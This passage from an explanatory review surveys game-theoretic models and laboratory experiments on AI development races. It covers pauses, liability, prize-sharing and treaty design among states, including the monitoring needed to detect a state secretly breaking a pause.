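Gan uses these results to judge the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six companies promise safety controls and audits but accept no limit on speed. In his model, the Accord doesn't slow the race because each developer gains as much from speeding up as before. Its audits could still lower the risk by increasing safety work, within the limits of the 25% example. Making the promises legally binding would not slow the race unless the law also limited speed.

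This result follows almost directly from the design of the model. Developers choose only their speed, so a policy that neither limits speed nor changes the rewards for it cannot slow them. The model doesn't include auditors who could find a dangerous flaw and persuade a board to delay a release. Gan acknowledges that he doesn't measure how well audits and oversight work.

### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

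Several of the most striking figures went into the model instead of coming out of it.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | Scenario by the AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Same scenario |
| Probability under a regime that caps each company's risk | 40% | Same scenario; Gan treats it as the result of a 12-month pause |
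| Number of developers | 3 | Same scenario |
| Capability research in a race | 50% of computing power | Gan's assumption |
| Prize's share of the total gain | 50% | Gan's assumption |
| Effect of a head start, κ | 0.075 a month | Gan chose it so that racing developers would spend 50% on capability research |

The first four values are scenario targets, and nobody has estimated them from data. The comparison of 18 months with 69 is therefore between an assumption and a result. The large role of the contest also follows partly from an assumption. Gan assumes that developers race at 50%, finds that the cost of delay and the hazard externality can't explain it, and attributes the rest to the contest. Such a contest is at least plausible, since a one-year lead over two equal rivals would raise a developer's chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

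Some results still hold when the inputs change. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months, the best common rule extends it to 84 months and lowers the risk from 75% to 4%. If the full-speed risk is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

The calculation fails for some other inputs. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, even developers with no prize to win would race faster than 50%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%, although his figure should be higher than theirs because it assumes a rapid takeoff. The calculation also fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months. If safety knowledge doesn't grow with time, delay only prolongs the danger, and neither racing developers nor developers under a common rule would slow down.

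### Can fear of catastrophe stop the race?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that developers may keep racing even when the danger is large. A developer that waits lets its rival go first. If the rival's AI is just as dangerous, the developer faces the same risk of catastrophe either way, so that risk gives it no reason to wait.

For example, suppose a developer that races has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which it loses D, whether or not it races. Racing is worth 50 − 0.2D and waiting is worth −0.2D, so racing is better by 50 however large D is. Once D exceeds 250, the developer expects to lose by racing but still prefers it to waiting. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe becomes worse. He also doubts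 that smaller disasters would serve as a warning, because the winner would still take everything.

This argument assumes that the probability of catastrophe stays the same if one developer waits. If waiting reduced it from 20% to 15%, racing would be better by only 50 − 0.05D, and the developer would wait whenever D exceeded 1,000.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which restraint does reduce the danger. They ask when profit-seeking firms could slow down without government involvement, as Dario Amodei and other AI executives proposed in September 2026. Two firms continually choose their speed, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in alignment research, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, and this risk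 never falls as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster as long as they survive. Let m be the growth rate of profits when two level firms race together, r the discount rate and λ a constant hazard above the threshold. Starting from the threshold, racing forever is worth 1/(r − m + λ) for each unit of current profit, and keeping pace with safety is worth 1/(r − gm). Pacing is worth at least as much when

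λ ≥ (1 − g)m.

If racing raises profits by 10% a year and safety advances at 60% of the maximum speed, the firms do better by pacing when the hazard is above 4% a year. But pacing lasts only if neither firm would gain by breaking away.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is an equilibrium at low risk, but lasting joint restraint is not if the firms start level. At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever no longer is. In between, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A common rule might need little enforcement in this middle range, because it would mainly assure each firm that the other will slow down. In Gan's model, such a rule would need strong enforcement, since each developer would gain by speeding up again.

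Pacing is easier to sustain when safety advances faster or firms care more about the future. In the winning-coalition model, by contrast, patience lets a leader keep more of the budget. Hidden progress makes pacing harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Requiring developers to disclose their internal capabilities could therefore help them pace themselves even without a speed limit.

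Tan also mentions a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which cooperation is stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of moving first. He argues that it describes a choice made before a race begins, whereas his own model describes a race already under way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pause at any time, even when they are ahead. The disagreement is therefore about whether a developer can still make the world safer by stopping after its rival has begun to race.

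### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make developers too slow to release their products. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show this in *AI Safety and Competition*, which models when two firms release their products. Each firm can release in the first period, or use that period for beta testing and release in the second. Testing never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it can miss an unsafe one. If 10% of products are unsafe and testing catches 80% of those, a product that passes still has a 2.2% chance of being unsafe. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can then withdraw it if it is unsafe.

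Early release can be tempting even when it loses money at first. In a simple example, testing is perfect, a safe product earns 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs its maker 9.5. With a 10% chance of being unsafe, an early release has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.95, or −0.05, in the first period. But if both products turn out to be safe, a firm that was the only one to release early keeps 70% of the second-period market instead of 50%. If the firms' risks are independent, both products are safe 81% of the time, so this advantage is worth 0.81 × 0.2, or about 0.16. Each firm therefore has a reason to release early, even though both would earn more by testing. The incentive is stronger when their products rely on similar technology, because the two are then more likely to be safe together.

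When testing is poor, each firm may wait for its rival to find out whether the technology is safe. This free-riding on information is the same problem that makes best-shot goods scarce. Firms release too early when the probability of an unsafe product is low, too few release early when it is moderate, and both wait, as they should, when it is high.

The model supports making firms liable for only part of the damage, because a firm ignores some of the harm from an unsafe product and some of the benefits of a safe one. If C is the benefit to consumers for each unit of profit and D is the harm to society, the best liability is D/(1 + C). For example, if a product earned its maker 1, gave consumers 3 and could do harm of 100, the best liability would be 25. Full liability would keep some worthwhile products off the market. However, the right liability aligns only the firms' joint interests with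 society's. Each firm may still want to beat the other, so Choi and colleagues also suggest reducing the advantage of going first and limiting how similar the technologies are. Choi and colleagues see a case for risk-based rules, such as those in the EU's AI Act, where policymakers can't do this.

### How the assumptions compare

| Model | Developers | Safety effort | Visible progress? | Who bears the catastrophe |
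|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Any number | Chosen, at the cost of speed | Three versions, from none to full | All teams equally |
| Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number | Chosen from scarce resources | No; firms choose once | All firms, even any that quit |
| Gan | Three in the main case | Fixed at 5% | No; each sets a constant research share | All developers lose what they stand to gain |
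| Fudenberg and Koh | Two | None; safety advances by itself | Yes, at once or after a lag | Both firms |
| Choi and colleagues | Two | Testing before release | Releases yes, tests no | The releasing firm in part, society the rest |

Choi and colleagues' model fits accidents that a firm can stop by withdrawing its product, and the others fit a catastrophe that ends the race for everyone. The results also depend on how each model treats safety. Developers in Gan's model can't respond to danger by doing more safety research, and those in Fudenberg and Koh's can't make the threshold rise faster, so both models may overstate how much speed matters. Developers in the first two models can choose safety directly, but they can't observe a rival's progress and respond to it.

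### When only one developer slows down

A developer that wants to be careful can promise to slow down regardless of what its rivals do. Rivals respond differently in different models. In a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a credible commitment by one firm leads its competitors to slow down too, and UChicago Harris reports that this can leave every firm better off.

Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

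In Gan's model, rivals might speed up when one developer slows down slightly. When a rival slows down, a developer is more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But as its chance of winning approaches 50%, a further head start also improves its odds more, which is a reason to speed up. Near equal speeds, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer would keep without winning, where N is the number of developers. This threshold is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 8 for four, so a modest pledge is less likely to slow rivals when there are more developers. Gan's main case is exactly at the threshold, where a very small pledge has no effect on rivals.

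In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a pledge can improve safety but make the developer lose the race. If there are two teams, the lead is again 0.2, e is 0.8, and the leader commits to a safety level of 0.6, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.4. The risk of disaster falls from 75% to about 60%, but the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.25 to about 0.08. The leader would probably not make such a pledge unless it valued safety for its own sake.

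A developer's response to a rival's pause also depends on who is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind keeps racing when the leader pauses, and slows down only after catching up. An outside observer might mistake this for a failed pledge. In Choi and colleagues' model, a promise not to release early can reassure a rival that fears missing out, but it can also take away the rival's chance to wait and learn from the early release. In Tan's model, the developer would keep racing regardless.

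A public project that put safety before speed could have an effect similar to a pledge. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry can improve welfare in some circumstances, partly because it encourages private firms to be more careful. But public entry also adds a competitor, and in their model this makes a race more dangerous if the newcomer behaves like the others. The project would therefore need protection from politicians who want it to win. If the project replaced one of Gan's three developers and moved at the coordinated speed, the other two would still spend 35% of their computing power on capability research. Belfield's joint project would do more if it replaced all three, though it might still race against projects in other countries.

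### Sharing the prize

If developers cut safety to win a prize, shrinking or sharing the prize should give them less reason to do so. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which developers promise to donate a large part of any extremely high profits from AI to good causes. Their main aim was fairness, but Bova and colleagues found that the clause could also make a race safer. Losing matters less to a team if the winner has to give much of its profit to causes that the team also values.

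In the example with a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.8, suppose the winner must donate half of the prize, and the teams regard such a donation as only 20% as bad as a disaster. The enmity that matters for their choices falls from 0.8 to

0.8 × (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.44.

The leader's safety level rises from 0.25 to 0.45, so the risk of disaster falls from 75% to 55%. The second team's expected payoff rises from 0.05 to about 0.23. The leader's also rises, from 0.25 to about 0.41 even after the donation, because it is more likely to survive and enjoy what it keeps. A donation of about 79% would make full safety possible.

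Bova and colleagues find that developers have more reason to join the clause when the race is more dangerous. They suggest that it take effect only after every competitor has signed, because developers who stayed out would otherwise share its safety benefits without paying. Collecting the money is the greater difficulty, because a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

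Gan's formula gives a rough idea of what a windfall clause would achieve, though he doesn't model one. If the three developers agreed to split half the prize equally, whoever won, π would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the risk from 75% to about 49%. This is a slightly larger reduction in risk than if every developer quintupled its safety spending.

Tan also recommends combining prize sharing with liability. In his two-player model, liability of 2D or more, where 2D is the combined loss of both players, removes the suicide region. He accepts that nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe, but argues that the threat would still deter deployment. However, a company can lose only what it owns. Prize sharing avoids this problem because the money exists only if the AI succeeds.

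Developers could remove the advantage of being first by publishing every capability finding immediately. No one could then get ahead, and any danger from new research would come from a frontier they all shared. In Gan's model, they would slow to the pace that the best common rule would set. Blomquist and colleagues worry that publishing safety research may help rivals improve their models, but in Gan's model helping rivals removes the reason to race. In practice, publication involves delays and omissions, which restore part of the advantage of being first, and foreign developers could use the findings too. Gan also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so his result doesn't include the risk that open findings might help people misuse it.

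## Models of agreements among states

A government can limit how fast developers advance in its own territory, but not abroad. In Gan's model of competing developers, the best common rule cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind, and calculates that it would overtake a country following this rule after about 14 months. The smallest constant share of computing power for capability research that keeps the country ahead is 0.85%, but the worldwide probability of catastrophe is then 72%, compared with 80% if both countries race. If the leader instead paused alone for 12 months to do safety research, the probability would fall to 29%, but the rival would overtake it during a longer pause. To reduce the risk much further, the country needs its rival to pause too. No world government can compel the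 rival to do so, so an agreement will hold only if both states prefer keeping it to breaking it.

### Why a demanding treaty attracts few members

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no outside power can enforce. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the model, members do what is best for the group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

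Suppose each of ten identical states can supply one unit of safety, which costs the supplier 1 and gives every state 0.4. A state acting alone would lose 0.6, so it supplies nothing. If all ten contributed, each would gain 10 × 0.4 − 1 = 3. A coalition of k members gains from contributing only if 0.4k exceeds 1, so it needs at least three members.

| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
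|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 21 |
| 10 | 3.0 | – | 30 |

The coalition of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would stop contributing, because each unit would cost 1 and bring them only 0.8 between them. The net benefit to the state that left would then fall from 0.2 to 0. But a fourth state has no reason to join, since it would get 0.6 as a member and already gets 1.2 as an outsider. The treaty therefore stops growing at three members, with a total net benefit to all states of 9 out of a possible 30.

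States can usually choose how much to do as well as whether to do it. In a version of the model published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), ten countries reduce pollution, and each further unit of reduction costs more than the last. The stable coalition again has three members. They triple their efforts, but the treaty achieves only 12% of the gain that full cooperation would bring. The coalition stays at three however many countries there are, so with 193 countries, the treaty would achieve about 0.03% of that gain by the same formula.

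Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a treaty can attract anywhere from no states to all of them. But when there are many countries, most sign only if cooperation would add little. If a unit of safety gave each state 0.15 instead of 0.4 in the ten-state example, a coalition would need seven members before it supplied any safety. That larger treaty would look more successful, but even full cooperation would bring each state only 0.5.

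Members cannot credibly threaten to punish a state severely for leaving. When a state leaves, the others reduce their own efforts, which hurts the state that left. In a large coalition, cutting back a lot would also hurt the remaining members, so they cut back only a little.

In theory, patient states that deal with one another repeatedly can sustain any level of cooperation by threatening to end it if one of them cheats. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, objects that states can renegotiate. After one of them cheats, the others may prefer a new deal to a punishment that harms them as well. With three or more states, full cooperation may then be impossible. The problem is less severe with two, which gives some hope for an agreement between the United States and China alone.

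### Rewards that only members receive

A state that leaves a coalition of four or more saves 1 and loses the 0.4 that its own unit gave it, so it gains 0.6. If leaving also costs it a benefit worth b, it will stay when

b ≥ 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

Full membership is therefore stable if the benefit is worth at least 0.6. For AI, the benefit could be access to chips or models. On the same principle, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would adopt a common carbon price and put tariffs on imports from non-members.

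A smaller benefit can keep every state in a weaker treaty. If members had to supply only a fifth of a unit each, leaving would save each of them 0.12, so a benefit of 0.12 would be enough. But the ten states together would then supply two units of safety, one fewer than the coalition of three. Barrett describes this as a choice between a "broad but shallow" treaty and a "narrow but deep" one. Everyone joins the broad treaty, but free-riding continues because every member provides too little.

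Barrett favours agreements with many states when sharing the work reduces its total cost. If each state's costs rise with the square of its effort, ten states can produce a given total for 30% of what three states would pay. This argument could apply to collecting incident reports, but it is weaker for slowing AI development, because most states have no frontier developer to restrain.

Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that an effective treaty must combine participation, compliance and substantial obligations. Nearly every country has joined the UN's framework convention on climate change, and compliance is perfect, but it doesn't require any of them to reduce emissions. Trade rules have worked better. After the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2002 and lost the case at the World Trade Organization, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically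 sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

The threat to exclude a state must also be credible. Trade sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, and Barrett thinks the ozone treaty's sanctions were credible mainly because members feared that production would move to non-members. A chip-producing state loses sales when it refuses to supply an outsider, but it also slows a possible rival, so it may be willing to carry out the threat. It may be less willing to resume supplies when the outsider offers to join.

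### Waiting until enough states have joined

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. In the ten-state example, a minimum of three protects early signatories, because a state that contributed alone would lose 0.6.

A minimum of ten signatories would achieve much more if states kept to it, but a state that expects the others to lower the minimum will refuse to sign. If nine states have signed and the minimum holds, the tenth gets 3 by signing and 0 by refusing. But if it refuses, the other nine would each get 9 × 0.4 − 1 = 2.6 by going ahead without it, so they have every reason to lower the minimum. The state that refused would then get 3.6, which is more than the 3 it would get by signing.

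Experience with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, supports this doubt. Its limits became binding only after enough countries had ratified, but Barrett says this rule did little to change countries' behaviour. After the United States decided not to ratify, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land. This concession kept them in the treaty but reduced the treaty's effect.

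A minimum membership works better when the reward for joining grows with the number of members. Suppose access to the club's chips and markets is worth 0.1 to a state for each other member. A state joining a coalition of three would gain only 0.3 from access, less than the 0.6 it would lose by contributing. Once there are seven members, an eighth would gain 0.7, so it would join, and the rest would follow. States then face a coordination problem, and a minimum of seven lets them commit without the risk of ending up in a smaller club.

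### When the reward adds to the danger

States want chips and advanced models partly because these speed up their own AI development. If the reward for joining led each new member to create extra hazard that lowered every state's payoff by 0.4, that hazard would cancel the safety the member supplied. States would still join if the reward was worth at least 1 to them, because nine-tenths of the extra hazard would fall on others, so the treaty could have full membership without making anyone safer.

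Some rewards carry less of this risk. A leading state could offer money, medical technology or help with cyber defence. It could also let members use its models through a service it monitors, offer only older models, or supply computing power for running models but not for training them. If a member breaks the rules, the leading state can cut off a service but cannot take back a copy of the model weights.

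But a state that relies on such a service has to trust the supplier. If it gives up its own frontier programme and the supplier then withdraws access, it has lost both. The two sides could reduce this risk by moving in small steps that either can reverse if the other breaks its word. A state with a strong programme may also want a say in how the leader develops AI, which would require the leader to share power as well as benefits. None of these promises would offer much assurance if the leader became powerful enough to break them without consequences.

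### Could self-interest lead two rivals to pause?

Barrett's theory compares the cost of contributing with the benefit of a public good. When the public good is avoiding a catastrophe, the benefit may be large enough to change the result. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility for two states developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually all economically relevant fields.

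In the model, each state either races, accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to maximise safety. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which may be greater than 1. The higher the technological uncertainty, σ, the harder it is to predict the winner from the two states' capabilities.

Suppose the states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, and racing is worth

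0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This falls below 0.5 when C exceeds about 1.6. A state that expects its rival to race needs a stronger reason to pause, because pausing would cut its own chance of winning to 18%. It pauses only if C exceeds 8.9. The formulas in the paper give these thresholds for equal states:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
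|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9. Between these values, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. A smaller winner's advantage or greater uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain.

When one state has a clear lead, the laggard is the obstacle to a pause. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both acted alike, with W and σ as in the top row. The leader pauses whatever its rival does once C exceeds 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until C exceeds 3.6.

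A state that pauses in this model can still reach superintelligence, and when both pause, one of them wins the prize safely. The model therefore fits an agreement to develop AI carefully more closely than a moratorium, which would postpone the prize for both and might be less attractive. The 15% risk is an assumption based on surveys of researchers. With a 5% risk, the threshold in the top row for pausing alongside a rival would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

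Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the government safety institutes that followed the UK's 2023 summit. This evidence indicates concern but doesn't measure any government's estimate of C. They expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain, and they acknowledge that two states may be unable to verify an agreement even when both want one. The preprint has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

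### How growing computing power shortens an agreement

Barrett argues that a treaty that can stop states from leaving can also stop them from cheating, since the worst a cheating state can do is behave like a non-member. With AI, however, a state that cheats might gain a lasting advantage before anyone notices.

In Gan's model of a pause, a leader and a follower stop capability research but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind, but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. At first the follower makes 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, and there are fewer left to absorb as it closes the gap. If the follower secretly resumes capability research, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it.

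The leader has less time to react as the pause continues, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme makes faster progress if it starts later. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

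In Gan's model, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1.0 from a race. A country that breaks the pause without being caught in time gets 3.2, and the other country gets 0.6. If the cheating is caught in time, both countries race and get 1.0. If the probability of being caught in time is p, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, so keeping the agreement is at least as good when p is 32% or more.

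Monitoring must therefore reach a 32% chance of detection within the time available. If it produces m findings a month on average and there are w months to react, m must be at least 0.383/w. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain from pausing instead of racing. So m can be at most about 0.056, and w must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9, and after that the monitoring needed would cost more than the agreement is worth.

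| Case | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower is six months behind but has equal computing power | Cannot start |
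| Countries are equal, and a 12-month secret advance is decisive | 12.4 |

Equal safety research helps by cutting the risk of catastrophe during the cooperative pause from 10% to 6.8%, so each country has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring. The last two rows are consistent with Roussel and colleagues' finding that near-equals are the most tempted to race. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

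The 32% standard may deter a calculating government, but a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. Keeping that rate below 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. Even at the start of the pause, each country would lose 5.2 to this monitoring, far more than the 1.5 it gains.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. He also repeats the calculation with the risks from the scenario behind his model, 80% for a race and 2.3% for a 36-month pause. At first, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible after six months of safety research, but the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

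The model also treats being overtaken as decisive. In Gan's main case, a leader that waited the full 36 months after the follower broke out would still reach the most advanced AI first. The estimated benefit of a pause also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme. Under that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the probability of catastrophe to 7%. If the follower's programme instead continues to completion, the probability is 79%.

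An agreement that also limited new chips would slow the loss of reaction time. Gan doesn't model such a limit, but he finds that the growth rate of computing power and the cost of monitoring affect the date more than the other inputs he varies.

### Several overlapping groups

States could belong to several small groups instead of one large one. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues, 2019) compares the two structures. Each player in the model contributes to its groups, joins without contributing, or stays out. Part of the benefit goes only to members, and the rest goes to everyone. The players don't know how much a contribution achieves, so they copy whoever seems to be doing best.

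In a single group, everyone receives the same benefit but only contributors give something up to provide it, so non-contributors always seem to do better. Other players copy them until cooperation collapses, no matter how valuable the good is.

States in overlapping groups can compare how contributors and non-contributors fare. Suppose five of ten states contribute, and each contribution costs the contributor 1 and gives every member of its group, including itself, 1.5. In a single group, contributors net 6.5 and the others 7.5. If the states instead meet in every possible group of three, a contributor's groups have an average of 1.89 contributors, including itself, while a non-contributor's groups have 1.11. Contributors then average 1.83 per group and the others 1.67, so states begin to copy the contributors, although payoffs are lower at first than in the single group.

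This advantage holds only if contributing brings the contributor more than it costs, as it does here (1.5 against 1), and if members get enough exclusive benefits to cover the cost of belonging. Overlapping groups remove ignorance about the return from contributing, but they don't create that return. In the earlier ten-state example, a state gets back only 0.4 of the 1 it spends, so better information wouldn't persuade it to contribute.

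Vasconcelos and colleagues also assume that players act the same way in every group and that all groups offer the same returns. A state might violate the first assumption by sharing incident reports in one group while helping its companies race in another. The model leaves out large players and punishment, and the researchers warn that running many groups has its own drawbacks. They don't recommend breaking up a broad arrangement that already works.

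### Which structure suits which good

| Kind of good | Small club | Overlapping clubs | Universal treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, such as incident reports | Supplies some, and outsiders free-ride | Can supply more if contributing pays | Supplies most if leaving is costly enough, otherwise little |
| Best shot, such as alignment research | Enough if it includes the most capable researchers | Allows several approaches but may duplicate work | Spreads the cost but adds little safety |
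| Weakest link, such as secured weights | Works if it includes every state with dangerous models | Works if no such state is left out | Works only if all these states comply |

For a best-shot good, adding members to an agreement mostly changes who pays. If one research project costs 1 and gives each of ten states a benefit of 0.4, the total gain is 3 whether three states share the cost or all ten do. A small club can therefore provide all the safety available if its members don't each wait for another to start.

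Broad participation matters more for a weakest-link good, but states have less reason to free-ride on it. Suppose securing its models costs each of ten states 1, and each gains 4 if all ten do so but nothing otherwise. Once nine have secured their models, the tenth nets 3 by doing the same. A clause that brings the agreement into force only if all ten join is credible, because the other nine would gain nothing by going ahead alone. But if each state expects the others to fail, none will secure its models.

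The clause also gives great bargaining power to a state that cares little about safety, since it can demand payment for its signature. The agreement may need few signatures, because only states with models worth stealing have to secure those models, but the number will grow as more states become able to train them.

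## Laboratory experiments and survey experiments

A state may leave its AI models unsecured because it expects others to do the same. Theory can't show how often people hold such expectations or act on them. Experimenters study this by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of the games in game-theoretic models, changing one rule at a time. Most of the players are students or online workers with a few pounds or euros at stake. Their choices are therefore better evidence of how a rule changes behaviour than of how much safety a government or company would supply.

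### Do larger groups free-ride more?

Olson expected large groups to supply less of a public good than small ones. Isaac, Walker and Williams tested this in *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1994) with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 students. In each round, the students divided tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account paid 1 to its owner, while a token in the group account paid either 0.3 or 0.75 to every member of the group.

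At a return of 0.3, a student who contributes a token loses 0.7, whatever the size of the group. The token earns 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 in total for a group of 4 and 30 for a group of 100. Many students contributed, although each would have earned more by keeping the tokens. At this return, the groups of 40 and 100 did better than the groups of 4 and 10. At a return of 0.75, size made little difference. Contributions fell when the researchers cut the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, where a token again earned only 1.2 for the whole group.

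In these experiments, large group size did not by itself cause free-riding. An incident report keeps its value to each reader however many others read it, much as a contributed token gave each member a fixed return, so a body with many members would not necessarily collect fewer reports per member than one with few. But the students in each group were in identical positions, while a few AI developers would have to write most of the reports. The large groups also played for extra course credit over several days instead of for cash in a single session, which may have changed how they played.

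### When the lowest effort counts

Players can't free-ride on one another in a weakest-link game, but Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil showed in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990) that cooperation can fail even so. They put 107 students into groups of 14 to 16. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned, in dollars,

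0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

In the first round, about a third of the students chose an effort of 7 and hardly anyone chose 1. After each round they learned the lowest effort in their group, and those who had chosen a higher effort lowered theirs. From the fourth round on, the lowest effort was 1 in every group, and by the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing 1. When students played in fixed pairs instead, most pairs settled on 7.

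Pairs need much less trust than large groups. If each of the other players has a 95% chance of choosing 7, a single partner will do so 95% of the time, but all 15 others in a group of 16 will do so only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). The large groups probably failed because players doubted that everyone else would choose 7.

Developers face the same difficulty in securing model weights. A governance arrangement can help by having inspectors check each developer's security and tell the others what they find, so that developers don't have to guess how secure the others are.

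### Known and unknown thresholds

In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg asked groups of ten students to prevent a catastrophe by contributing chips. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, the catastrophe occurred and every member lost €15. The students could propose a target and make pledges beforehand, but nobody could enforce them.

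When the students know the threshold, they can divide the total so that each student's contribution is essential. If nine of them contribute 15 chips each, the group reaches the threshold only if the tenth does the same. The last five of those chips cost the tenth student €5 and pay back €0.25, but contributing them also avoids a €15 loss for that student.

In another version of the game, the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200 chips, so each additional expensive chip within that range lowers the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The chip costs the student who contributes it €1 and gains that student €0.20, of which €0.15 comes from the lower risk and €0.05 from the direct return. The ten students together gain €2, so each would prefer that someone else pay for the chip.

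The students' behavior largely fit this reasoning. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided catastrophe, even when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Cooperation collapsed in groups that didn't know the threshold.

Nobody knows exactly how capable an AI model must be to cause a catastrophe, or how much safety work would prevent one. Fudenberg and Koh's model avoids this problem by giving firms a definite safety threshold. If governments react as the students did, a scientific panel could help more by narrowing the estimate of where the danger begins than by better estimating how bad it would be. States might also agree on a limit of their own, but it would create the same incentive only if they believed crossing it would bring disaster.

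### Joining a coalition to supply a public good

Barrett's theory predicts that few states will join a treaty that makes its members act in the interest of the whole membership. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm tested this kind of theory in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* and found that similarly few players joined when membership required them to take full account of the benefits they could bring one another.

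McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) studied coalitions that, like many treaties, need a minimum number of members. The players voted on the minimum before deciding whether to join. In theory, players who want only to maximise their earnings will vote for an efficient minimum, and the coalition will form. The players' behaviour instead fitted a model in which some people dislike inequality and may therefore insist on a larger coalition than efficiency requires, or prevent an efficient one from forming.

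In the treaty example with ten states, the stable coalition of three gives each member a net benefit of 0.2 and each outsider 1.2. A state concerned only with its own payoff would join if the coalition would fail without it, because 0.2 is better than nothing. A state that resented supporting seven free-riders might refuse, leaving all ten with nothing.

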